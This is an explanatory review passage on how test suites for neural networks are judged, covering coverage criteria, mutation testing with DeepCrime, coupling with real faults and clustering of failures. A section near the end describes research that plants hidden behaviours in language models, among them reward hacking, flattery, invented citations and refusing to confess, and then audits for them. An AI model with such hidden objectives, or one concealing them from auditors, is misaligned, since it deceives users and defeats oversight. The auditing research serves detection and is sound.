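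NLC produced this order for all three image classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also did so for a film-review classifier, where the researchers shuffled words instead of adding noise. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the ordinary set added 6,006 to the NLC of the training data, while the larger artificial set added 113 and the smaller one 11. Most of the older criteria gave the highest score to the largest set. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage with 100 sections rose by 8.5 percentage points for the ordinary set and by 28.4 points for the larger artificial one. Even if one rejects the assumed ranking, a criterion that gives a high score to thousands of noisy copies of 100 photographs is flawed as a measure of variety.

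A second experiment used adversarial examples as a stand-in for defects. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary test set added 1.0 to NLC, while examples from two adversarial methods added 2.4 and 22.9. Neuron coverage showed the opposite pattern, rising by 2.15 points for the ordinary set but by only 0.90 and 1.43 points for the adversarial examples.

Boundary coverage and DSA-based surprise coverage also rose more for the adversarial examples. As a check, the researchers perturbed 1,000 test images with the same methods but kept only changes that left the model's predictions intact. With one method, these images reached 463 new surprise buckets on ResNet50, compared with 146 for the full test set of 10,000. Surprise coverage apparently rose because of the perturbation itself, whether or not it caused a wrong answer. NLC rose by only 0.20 for the same images.

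The guided-mutation experiment is closer to how a tester might use coverage. The researchers started from 1,000 test images and repeatedly changed them, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. A guided run kept a changed image, and could change it again, only if the image raised coverage and had not changed too much. Each run ended after 10,000 iterations or six hours. The table shows how many of the resulting images made ResNet50 fail.

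| Guidance | CIFAR-10: failing / generated | ImageNet: failing / generated |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC did best on both datasets. Some older criteria were nearly useless as guides because changes to the images rarely raised them, so the runs kept few images or none. The failures under NLC were also more varied. On ImageNet, the wrong answers covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for the random run.

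The size of NLC's advantage over random mutation is hard to interpret. The random run kept the first change it tried, whereas a guided run could try up to 50 for each image it kept. The random run also skipped the check on how much an image had changed, so it is unsurprising that its images looked less natural. The comparison with top-k patterns is fairer because the two runs differed only in the criterion. NLC was still well ahead, with 87% of its CIFAR-10 images failing against 64% for top-k patterns. These figures are for failing inputs, though, and nobody established how many defects caused them.

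### The formal objections to NLC

Kim and colleagues question whether NLC is a coverage criterion, because adding tests to a suite can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 on a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite can find every fault the smaller one could.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated the problem, so they update NLC only when a new test would increase it. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests have no effect. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises only to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added.

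To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores. The largest drop was 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and 10.42% on ImageNet. A drop of this size wouldn't reverse a difference like 6,006 against 113, but it could matter when two suites have similar scores. For instance, in an experiment with an image generator, Yuan and colleagues found that NLC fell by only about 8% when they removed half of the inputs.

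Another objection is that the last layer dominates NLC's sum over layers. It supplied over 89% of the total in every case that Kim and colleagues examined, so NLC depends little on the rest of the network. They mention a possible defense, that deeper layers represent more meaningful features and that researchers who have to choose a single layer often choose the deepest, but note that NLC was supposed to combine information from all layers. They suggest reporting each layer separately, though one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

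Adding up absolute values also discards information about how the neurons are related. Kim and colleagues give two matrices with the same sum. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third. In the other, the first varies with the third and the second is independent. They propose using the determinant, which differs between the two matrices, but acknowledge that it would not solve the other problems. A practical drawback is that the determinant is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, as is the case for tests A, B and C above.

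NLC has no maximum either, so a tester cannot say that a suite has reached 80% coverage or use such a figure to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to raise the value as high as they can.

These objections matter less when the purpose is to generate tests. A generator needs a signal that favours one input over another, and it can stop when its time runs out. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could be useful for this purpose, apart from the problem of decreasing values. They also consider the guided mutation experiment well designed.

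The clown example shows why that remaining problem could be serious. Suppose a layer has only the nose neuron and the red neuron, each with an output of 0 or 1. An ordinary face gives (1, 0) and a red car gives (0, 1), for an NLC of 0.25. Adding a clown, (1, 1), lowers it to about 0.17, because noses and redness are no longer mutually exclusive. A generator that keeps only inputs that raise NLC would discard the clown image. A new combination of familiar features can therefore lower the score, though it may not always do so in a real network, which has many more neurons, some of which might respond strongly to a clown.

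### What a plateau shows

Coverage usually rises quickly over the first few tests and then levels off. A test suite can cover every item a criterion counts long before it has found all of the model's failures, so a plateau doesn't show that testing is nearly complete. In the digit experiment by Feng and colleagues, for instance, neuron coverage reached its maximum after 22 of the 10,000 images.

Different criteria can also level off at very different points on the same inputs. When Yuan and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 test set on ResNet50, boundary coverage stayed at zero, while the count of top-10 patterns rose with every image. They warn against treating saturation as proof that the tests have revealed all of a network's behaviour.

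Plateaus in NLC need particular care because the variance of a random sample stabilizes once the sample is large enough to estimate it, even if rare behaviours have yet to appear. A stable variance therefore may not indicate nearly complete exploration, although Yuan and colleagues suggest that it does. Suppose a neuron's output normally has a variance of 1, and one input in 1,000 triggers a behaviour that shifts the output by 3. Including that behaviour raises the variance by only about 1%, so the curve looks flat whether or not the tests trigger it.

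When a coverage criterion counts separate items, the tester can measure how flat the coverage curve is by applying the Good–Turing estimate to those items instead of to defects. The estimate is again the number of items seen in exactly one test, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 photographs at random and records the top-k pattern of each. If 30 patterns have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next photograph shows a new pattern is about 30/1,000, or 3%. If only five patterns have appeared exactly once after 5,000 photographs, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and the tester would need about 1,000 more photographs, on average, to see another new pattern. The estimate is a probability because each photograph has one top-k pattern. Under k-multisection coverage, each test reaches many sections at once, so the same formula estimates the average number of new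 sections per test.

This works because the next photograph, if the tester draws it in the same way, is about as likely to show a new pattern as a photograph picked at random from the 1,000 and looked at last. That photograph shows a new pattern only if none of the other 999 has the same one, which is true of 30 out of the 1,000.

Whether the estimate also applies to defects depends on how well the criterion separates behaviours. If every input that triggers an undiscovered defect also produces a new pattern, the next test is no more likely to find a new defect than a new pattern. With a 0.1% chance of a new pattern, the tester would then expect at most one new defect in 1,000 tests, which would be a strong reason to trust a plateau. But this condition fails for the sky shortcut if a sunlit castle produces the same pattern as a sunlit palace. The tester could then see no new patterns for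 thousands of tests while the defect remained undiscovered.

The estimate also fails when the generator adapts to what it has found, as the guided runs in the NLC experiment do. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 images and keeps only the 300 that showed a new pattern when generated. Each pattern occurs once among the kept images, so the formula gives 300/300, or 100%, even if the last 2,000 images showed nothing new.

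Counting all 10,000 images can still give too low an estimate. If the generator makes 50 variants of one promising image, most may repeat its pattern, which leaves few patterns seen only once and lowers the estimate. The next image it varies could then lead to dozens of new patterns. Past tests no longer represent the next one because the generator has changed how it draws them.

A tester can still measure the current rate of discovery directly by pausing the generator's additions to its pool of images and drawing, say, 500 more images from that pool. If 10 of them show patterns that no earlier image showed, the rate is about 2%. That figure applies only until the generator starts adapting again.

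## The case for judging suites only by known defects

When Yuan and colleagues evaluated the coverage criterion NLC, nobody knew how many defects the tested networks had, so they judged each criterion by whether it ranked test suites in the order they expected. Kim and colleagues object that an expected order can't serve as ground truth, because coverage and fault-revealing power are different properties. They would judge a criterion by how it responds to suites that differ in their power to expose varied defects, ideally defects that developers have encountered. On this view, a tester comparing two suites should run both on models with known defects and count how many each suite exposes.

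### Rankings assumed in advance

Yuan and colleagues had a practical reason for assuming an order. A network can receive infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check a claim that a suite has exercised 70% of its behaviour. Researchers can, however, build suites whose order looks obvious and see whether coverage agrees. For fault-revealing power, they assumed two rankings:

1. Adversarial examples rank above the ordinary test set. The researchers made them from training images with two attack methods, PGD and CW, which fooled the networks more than 98% of the time.
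2. The ordinary test set of 10,000 images ranks above 1,000 test images that the researchers perturbed without changing the network's predictions.

The high ranking of adversarial suites is correct if a fault is a failing input, since nearly every image in those suites makes the network fail. But this makes the triggered-fault count the standard for judging coverage, and whether that count reflects defects is just as uncertain as whether coverage does. Thousands of adversarial images might all exploit one weakness. Kim and colleagues add that a suite made only of such images leaves out difficult ordinary inputs that no attack method produces. A suite of edge cases may also cover little of the network, so a sound coverage criterion could give an adversarial suite a lower score than the test set.

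The ranking of perturbed images mattered more for the comparison because it separated NLC from its closest competitors. Only NLC gave these images the expected rank for all three networks and both attack methods.

Kim and colleagues reply that the perturbed images may be good tests. The perturbation pushes an image towards a decision boundary, where a small change can alter the network's answer. A slightly different network, such as a retrained version, could easily get that image wrong. In their mutant experiment, the perturbed set killed 46 of 101 mutants and the ordinary test set killed 44. They present this result as a direct contradiction of the assumed ranking.

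That conclusion rests on a difference of two mutants, which is too small to support it. Both suites ran on the same mutants, so only the mutants that one suite killed and the other missed are evidence of a difference between them. If the perturbed set killed every mutant the test set did, plus two more, the exact p-value is 0.5, the chance that two coin tosses come up the same. Any other overlap that gives totals of 44 and 46 has a higher p-value. For example, it is 0.83 if the perturbed set killed 12 mutants that the test set missed and missed 10 that the test set killed.

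The suites also seem to differ in size from those in the original claim. Yuan and colleagues perturbed a tenth of the test set, and gave the difference in size as one reason for their ranking. Kim and colleagues describe perturbing the original test set, which suggests that they used all 10,000 images. If so, their result indicates that perturbed images are about as useful as ordinary ones in equal numbers, but not that 1,000 perturbed images are as useful as 10,000 ordinary ones. Accuracy measured on 1,000 images is about three times as noisy, so the smaller set would probably have killed fewer mutants.

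Kim and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but their main argument doesn't depend on everything they claim it shows. A ranking can serve as ground truth only if we have good reason to think it is always right. The perturbed images seemed weak because they caused no new wrong answers, yet they did about as well as ordinary images against the mutants.

The researchers also challenged the assumption that 10,000 real photographs are more varied than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. They made a histogram of the neurons' activations for each suite. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images gave nearly the same histogram as a full set, with a divergence of 5.87 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.14 × 10⁻² when all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar ones.

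This objection is less convincing, because a small random sample can match the averages of a large set and still lack its rare cases. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a castle in sunshine, a set of 10,000 will include about ten. A random sample of 100 will include none about 90% of the time, and adding faint noise to those 100 photographs won't produce one.

Comparing coverage criteria theoretically doesn't show which finds more faults either. One criterion subsumes another if every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Kim and colleagues expect that most criteria for neural networks don't subsume one another in either direction. Even when one criterion subsumes another, it isn't guaranteed to find more faults. They conclude that the only workable way to compare criteria is to try them on many types of fault, using artificial faults until a comprehensive collection of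 real ones exists.

### Real defects

Real defects are the most convincing to test against because nobody can say that a researcher invented them to suit a method. The taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues describes such defects, but testing a suite requires a faulty model that runs, a repaired version to compare it with, and data to run both on.

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* examines whether existing collections contain real faults. It counts a fault as real only if both the faulty and the repaired code match a source in which developers reported them, because someone who rebuilds a bug from a forum post may have to invent the missing parts. The paper also objects to models trained on unrepresentative data, since their faults may never arise in a system anyone would use.

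Few reported faults meet even the basic requirement of being reproducible. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites Morovati and colleagues, who found in 2023 that only 3.48% of GitHub issues and 2.93% of Stack Overflow posts about deep learning faults were reproducible. It also reports that Jahangirova and colleagues, in their study of fault benchmarks, could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated datasets.

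Ahmed and colleagues then assembled a collection from four public ones. Of the 221 faults listed, they could use 86. Their reasons for excluding the others included program crashes, missing test data and tasks other than classification. Of the faults they kept, 34 involve training settings such as the learning rate, 33 involve activation functions, 20 involve the loss function and 20 involve the quality of the training data. These numbers add up to more than 86 because one fault can combine several mistakes.

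Some of the 86 bugs would be of little use for ranking test suites. In one case, the faulty network and the repaired one both get perfect accuracy, so the available tests can't reveal the mistake through wrong answers. Another bug comes with only 20 training examples, and three share an artificial dataset so easy to learn that almost every altered network reaches perfect accuracy. A mistake in a practice project's code is still real, but finding it may be weak evidence of how well a suite would find defects in a large model in use.

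For faults in data, even the repair can be uncertain. The collection that supplied 19 such faults has no definitive corrected datasets, so Ahmed and colleagues tried all the relevant cleaning methods on each faulty dataset and treated the version that gave the best performance as the repaired one. This is reasonable, but it partly defines the defect by what the available cleaning methods could improve.

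Real faults are scarce, so researchers often add artificial ones. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), for instance, tests fault-locating tools on nine real faults and on artificial ones made by mutating classifiers for digits, small photographs and news articles.

### How DeepCrime makes and kills mutants

The mutants in that study and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues came from DeepCrime, a tool that three of the researchers behind the taxonomy presented in 2021. They derived its changes, called mutation operators, from mistakes that developers had described on Stack Overflow and GitHub and in interviews. They proposed 35 operators and implemented 24:

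| What DeepCrime changes | Operators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | Give some of the examples wrong labels |
| Training settings | 4 | Lower the learning rate |
| Activation functions | 3 | Make a layer's activation linear |
| Regularisation, which limits overfitting | 5 | Change the dropout rate |
| Weights | 3 | Change how their starting values are set |
| Loss function | 1 | Replace it with another |
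| Optimiser | 2 | Replace it with another |
| Validation data | 1 | Remove it |

A tester who wants to score a suite with DeepCrime goes through these steps:

1. The tool applies one operator to the training code or data, for example by deleting half of the training examples.
2. It trains several copies of the altered network, and the tester also needs several copies of the original. Training involves chance, so two copies of the same network give slightly different answers.
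3. The tester runs the suite on all the copies and compares the accuracy of the two groups.
4. If the altered copies do clearly worse, the suite has killed the mutant.

The usual rule for a kill, which goes back to work by Jahangirova and Tonella in 2020, relies on statistics because a single wrong answer could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy has to be statistically significant, and it also has to be large enough to matter. Suppose a suite gives these results over five training runs:

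| Network | Accuracy in each run (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8, 92.1, 92.0, 91.7, 92.4 | 92.0 |
| Mutant 1 | 91.9, 92.2, 91.6, 92.3, 91.5 | 91.9 |
| Mutant 2 | 89.0, 89.6, 88.7, 89.3, 89.4 | 89.2 |

Mutant 1 survives because its runs overlap with the original's. The suite kills mutant 2, whose best run is two points below the original's worst. With only these two mutants, the mutation score is 50%.

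The score depends on how severe the changes are. Almost any suite would kill a network trained without 99% of its data, and probably none would kill one trained without 0.01%. DeepCrime therefore searches for settings that a suite can detect, but not trivially. If deleting half of the data is clearly detectable, the tool might try a quarter next, and then a value between the two if a quarter has no visible effect. When there is a list of options, as with activation functions, it tries each one.

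A mutation score doesn't register mistakes that the original network and its mutants share, because a suite kills a mutant only if the mutant does worse than the original. If the original tells castles from palaces by the sky, its mutants will probably do the same, and none of the kills will reveal the shortcut. In the extreme case, a suite of images that every copy of the original gets wrong can't kill any mutants, because accuracy can't fall below zero, but it might still expose several of the original's defects. The score measures how well a suite detects new mistakes of the kinds that DeepCrime introduces, and the tester has to assume that a suite good at this is also good at finding the defects already there.

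Averaging over the suite can also hide a rare defect. If a mutant gets ten more images wrong out of 10,000, its accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points, about the same drop as mutant 1 in the table. A suite that concentrated on the affected images would easily kill this mutant.

### Whether mutants behave like real defects

One objection to DeepCrime is that its mutants are artificial. Its operators imitate mistakes that developers made, but a network trained on deliberately mislabelled data may fail on quite different inputs from one trained on accidentally mislabelled data. Real bugs also often combine several mistakes, while DeepCrime makes one change at a time.

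People who test ordinary software have faced the same objection for decades. Their usual answer is the coupling effect, described by DeMillo and colleagues in 1978, which holds that tests that detect simple errors will also detect most complex ones. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Just and colleagues found in 2014 that suites with higher mutation scores were also better at detecting real faults in several Java projects. Petrović and colleagues reported in 2021 that tests written to kill mutants at Google also detected real bugs.

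Papadakis and colleagues qualified this in a 2018 study of C and Java programs. Larger suites kill more mutants and find more real faults, so the two are correlated. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was weak, although those with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more faults than random ones. Mutation scores therefore need the same control for suite size as coverage does.

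Ahmed and colleagues describe their study as the first direct comparison of mutants with real faults in neural networks. For each of 86 bugs, they made mutants from the repaired network and compared them with the faulty version. They trained each network five times and recorded which test inputs the repaired network got right and the altered one got wrong. An input's killing probability is the share of the five runs in which this happened.

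Coupling strength measures how much of a mutant's detection also applies to the real fault. If m(t) is the killing probability of test input t for the mutant and f(t) is its killing probability for the real fault, then

coupling strength = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t).

The researchers also used a stricter measure of similarity, which divides the same overlap by Σ max(m(t), f(t)). It is high only if the mutant and the fault fail on mostly the same inputs. A suite with three inputs shows the difference:

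| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, while similarity is 1.0/2.8, or 0.36. Most of what detects the mutant also detects the fault, but input 3 always detects the fault and never the mutant. A mutant can therefore be strongly coupled to a defect and still reproduce only a small part of it.

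The study mainly compares two ways of making mutants. DeepCrime changes the data or code before training, so the mistake affects what the network learns. Another tool, DeepMutation++, alters a network that has already been trained, for example by adding noise to its weights or swapping two neurons. Earlier studies cited by Ahmed and colleagues found this method 61 to 150 times faster, and making DeepCrime's mutants took days for some of the bugs.

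Mutants made before training were more strongly coupled to real faults than those made by DeepMutation++. The effect size was 0.758 with DeepMutation++'s default settings and 0.467 when the comparison also included more drastic settings, and both differences were significant (p < 0.001). An effect size of 0 would mean that neither type had an advantage, and 1 would mean that mutants made before training did better on every bug. These figures measure the gap between the two types of mutant, not the correlation between mutants and real faults, so 0.758 does not show that mutants are highly realistic.

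Coupling was moderate, with a median above 0.50 for most of DeepCrime's operators and about 0.60 for the best. Similarity was much lower, with medians between about 0.15 and 0.25. Mutants resembled mistakes in training code more closely than they resembled problems in the data, such as missing values and duplicates. This is a concern because gaps and errors in data are among the defects testers of AI models most want to find.

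Some of the overlap may also have little to do with the mistakes. Every network has borderline inputs, and almost any change in training can alter its answers on them. A mutant and a faulty network may therefore fail on the same borderline images even if their defects are unrelated. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the random seeds, which makes runs easier to compare, but a change to the data or code still alters the course of training. Measuring how strongly mutants couple to the real faults of other networks trained on the same data would show how much overlap to expect by default.

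The study supports Kim and colleagues' choice of DeepCrime over a tool that alters trained networks. It doesn't show that a suite with a higher mutation score finds more real defects, because coupling strength compares responses to individual inputs and Ahmed and colleagues didn't rank suites. Papadakis and colleagues and Just and colleagues did compare suites' mutation scores with their detection of real defects, but for ordinary programs.

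### Planted behaviours in language models

Retraining a large language model dozens of times to make mutants would cost far too much. Researchers instead take a finished model, train it a little further to give it an unwanted behaviour, and check whether an auditor who hasn't been told about the behaviour can find it. The auditor may be a person or another model, and usually chooses each prompt after seeing earlier answers, so this isn't a test of a fixed suite. But success is still judged by whether the auditor finds a defect that the researchers already know about.

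In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. Later that year, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent from Anthropic that solved the same problem in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, partly because a single agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. In a separate test on models with ten planted quirks, an agent that searched for prompts that bring out worrying behaviour identified seven, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

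A single planted behaviour can't show whether a method works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour was planted in four ways, by combining two methods of teaching it with two methods of hiding it.

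The researchers taught the model a behaviour by training it either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. These models often confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the prompts that drew out confessions and trained the models not to confess in response to them. The simpler version of this training used rewritten answers that revealed nothing, and the more thorough version also penalised the original confessions.

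The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a second model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools:

| What the agent could use | Planted behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a method that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
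| Chat and summaries of 50 suspicious conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and many varied prompts for writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many varied texts to complete | 58.0% |

Even with the best tool, the agent failed to name the behaviour in 42% of its investigations, although having ten guesses made the task easier than giving a single diagnosis.

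A high failure count may not mean that a suite helps find defects, as the suspicious conversations suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues used a tool called Petri to run a model through 106 scenarios, then kept the 50 conversations that scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour. These were in effect a suite chosen for its failing inputs, yet the agent identified slightly fewer planted behaviours with them than without. It relied heavily on the summaries and asked only about a third as many questions of its own. The scenarios were also fairly narrow, so a different set might have helped more.

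An average over 14 behaviours can also hide differences in what each tool finds. The agent recognised a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations when it had Petri's conversations, compared with 17 when it used only chat. For a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, the numbers were 37 with the conversations and 60 without. A developer could reasonably want both tools, but a ranking by overall success rate wouldn't show this. Testing with known defects reveals these differences, whereas a count of suspicious conversations wouldn't show which behaviours caused them.

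The results also show that an agent can trigger a defect without recognising it. One planted behaviour made the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A suite containing those conversations would have exposed the failures, but the developer would still not have known what to fix. AuditBench's success rate is therefore a stricter measure than fault-revealing power, and a low rate may be due to the investigator as well as the prompts.

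In other cases, finding the defect depended on using the right prompts. The agent rarely noticed that the model favoured Anthropic researchers when it used only chat, since it had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. Another tool has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models with the simpler training against confession, depending on how the researchers had taught the models the behaviour.

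As with mutants, the results depend on how the researchers created the defects. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the simpler training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and had the more thorough training. On those harder models, nine of the 12 tools gave worse results than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

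The most successful tool probably led partly because of how the researchers taught the behaviours. Asking a model to continue a piece of text is a good way to bring out what it has learned from documents, and this tool raised the success rate to 86.6% on the easiest models. Someone who tested only models trained with documents would have concluded that the tool finds nearly everything.

Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that brief training on one behaviour changes only a small part of a model's internal representations. That may make planted behaviours easier to find than problems that develop gradually during ordinary training. The benchmark can also undercount the real defects auditors find, because Llama had quirks of its own before any were planted, and an auditor gets no credit for reporting them.

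Newer methods may not rely on finding the right prompt. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a small number of a model's parameters on a fixed set of examples, which can make a hidden behaviour appear even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The evidence comes from controlled settings, and the researchers haven't yet compared the method with other auditing methods.

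## Do many failing inputs mean many defects?

Few models come with a list of known defects. A tester who has only failing inputs can try to sort them by cause, grouping similar failures into clusters and counting the clusters. The triggered-fault count would be a reasonable guide to the number of defects if suites with more failing inputs also had more clusters and each cluster had its own cause, but both conditions need evidence.

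### From failing inputs to clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues developed a clustering method for image classifiers that later studies have adopted. It has five steps:

1. Collect the images that the model gets wrong, from the training set as well as the test set.
2. Describe each image by 512 numbers from VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet, and add the correct label and the model's wrong answer.
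3. Compress these features into fewer numbers with an algorithm called UMAP, which tries to keep similar images close together.
4. Run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for regions where many images lie close together. Each such region is a cluster. The images outside them are noise, and the researchers discard them.
5. Treat each cluster as one defect. A suite exposes the defect if at least one of its failing inputs belongs to the cluster.

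Zhang and colleagues used DBSCAN, a simpler algorithm related to HDBSCAN, for the fourth step. The tester chooses a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and any other point within the radius of a core point belongs to that core point's cluster.

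Suppose that UMAP has compressed seven failing inputs to a single number each: 0, 0.5, 1, 4, 4.5, 5 and 9. If the minimum is three points, the result depends on the radius:

| Radius | Clusters | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | all seven inputs |
| 1 | 0 to 1, and 4 to 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 to 5 | 9 |

The same failures therefore give an estimate of zero, two or one defects. To choose between such settings, researchers score the clusters. The Silhouette score of a point is

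(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. With a radius of 1, the point at 0.5 has a = 0.5 and b = 4, so it scores 0.875. The average over all points is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. A second score, DBCV, makes a similar comparison using density, which suits clusters with irregular shapes. Both range from −1 to 1.

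Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried many settings and kept those with the best scores. They also drew heat maps of the features to check that the images in a cluster resembled each other. For six combinations of model and dataset, they found 85 to 187 clusters, with Silhouette scores of 0.64 to 0.75. Between 3% and 9% of the failing test images were noise.

These scores measure how cleanly the failures separate into clusters, not whether each cluster has a single cause. If half of a model's failures are on daytime photographs and half on night-time ones, a daytime cluster and a night-time cluster might score very well even if the failures in each came from five different defects.

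The scores also depend heavily on the features. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues obtained a Silhouette score of 0.91 with features from the language model RoBERTa, but only 0.43 with ELECTRA and 0.16 with BERT, which are models of the same general kind. For malware, replacing UMAP with an older compression method, principal component analysis, lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.06. Some of that gap may come from UMAP itself, because one of its settings controls how tightly it can pack points together. A tester who computes the score on the compressed features can raise it by changing that setting, without learning anything more about the failures.

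### Comparing the two counts

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods across 30 combinations of model and test data, using suites of 50 to 200 inputs, with a mean size of 125. In the 22 combinations with classifiers, DSA, which favours inputs whose activations are unusual, led on both failure count and cluster count. Its suites averaged 105.11 failing inputs in 10.16 clusters, compared with 59.14 in 6.93 for DeepGini. In the eight combinations with networks that predict steering angles, neuron coverage was in the top statistical group six times on each measure. Picking a method by its average failure count would therefore have led to the same choice as picking it by its average cluster count.

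The averages conceal large differences between settings, however. This table gives the number of failing inputs and the number of clusters they form:

| Test inputs | Random selection | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, half adversarially altered | 11 in 3.25 | 39.75 in 9 | 124 in 21.75 |
| Digits, half corrupted | 14.25 in 4.75 | 76.75 in 13 | 115 in 14.5 |
| Digits, half adversarially altered | 61.25 in 11.25 | 118.25 in 16.5 | 125 in 6.75 |
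| Film reviews, linear model | 21.25 in 4 | 68.5 in 2 | 123 in 2 |

More failing inputs do not always mean more defects. They seem to for Android apps, where there was one cluster for every three to six failing inputs. But on the corrupted digits, DSA found 38 more failing inputs than DeepGini and only 1.5 more clusters. On the adversarial digits, every input that DSA chose made the model fail. Random selection found half as many failures, but they formed more clusters. On the film-review model, too, more failures came with fewer clusters.

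The adversarial digits are the most useful case because the model fails on about half of them, so most methods found many failures. Six methods, including random selection, each found about 60 failing inputs in 11 to 14 clusters. Two others each found about 107, but in a similar number of clusters (10.5 and 13.25). DeepGini found more failing inputs and more clusters than any of these eight methods, so a high failure count doesn't rule out variety.

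Some agreement between the two counts is guaranteed, because a suite can't have more clusters than failing inputs. On a malware detector that is right 99.22% of the time, random suites averaged 0.75 failing inputs and no clusters, while DSA's suites averaged 93.25 failing inputs and 13.75 clusters. Cases like this make the averages agree, but they give little evidence about whether the hundredth failing input reveals anything that the first 99 did not. It would be fairer to draw, say, 50 failing inputs at random from each suite and count their clusters. Ecologists use this method to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

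DSA's results varied widely with the kind of data. Its suites had about 12 clusters on digits, 18 on Android apps and 2 on film reviews, so its overall average of 10 describes none of them well. On four film-review classifiers tested with ordinary reviews, its suites averaged about 120 failing inputs in two clusters, while a method called DAT found about 33 in seven clusters. DAT uses DeepGini's score to choose among inputs that resemble the training data and picks the others at random. Zhang and colleagues recommend DSA for finding faults in classifiers generally, but by their cluster counts it would be a poor choice for these four.

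The published tables also contain some errors. Besides the impossible counts for one malware detector, they list a negative number of clusters for one steering network, and identical cluster counts for all 15 methods on two different sets of film reviews. Leaving out the malware detector would lower DSA's average only from 10.16 to 9.86 clusters, but because of these errors, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

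### When more failures form fewer clusters

Adding inputs to a suite can't reduce the number of defects it exposes, but it can reduce the number of clusters. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on one film-review classifier with suites of 500 to 1,000 inputs. DeepGini gives each input a fixed score and selects the highest-scoring ones, so its larger suites contain all of its smaller ones. As the suites grew, the average number of failing inputs rose from 62.75 to 356.17, while the average number of clusters fell from 3 to 2.33.

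Unless this is another error in the tables, it suggests that the researchers clustered each suite's failures separately. New failures can then join two clusters by filling the gap between them. In the example with seven inputs and a radius of 1, adding failures at 2 and 3 turns the two clusters into one, so the estimated number of defects falls even though the tester has found more failures.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoid this problem by clustering all the known failures once and then checking which clusters each suite reaches. Adding tests to a suite can't lower its count. The count still depends on which failures they clustered, so a different collection of failures could produce a different list of supposed defects.

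Separate clustering also gives low counts to suites with a few varied failures. In the building classifier example, suite A has 100 sunlit castles that fail because of the sky, and suite B has five failing inputs with five different causes. If a cluster needs at least three similar inputs, all five failures in suite B count as noise, and its cluster count is zero. Suite A has at least one cluster if its castles look alike. The cluster count would then wrongly rank suite A above suite B, as the failure count does.

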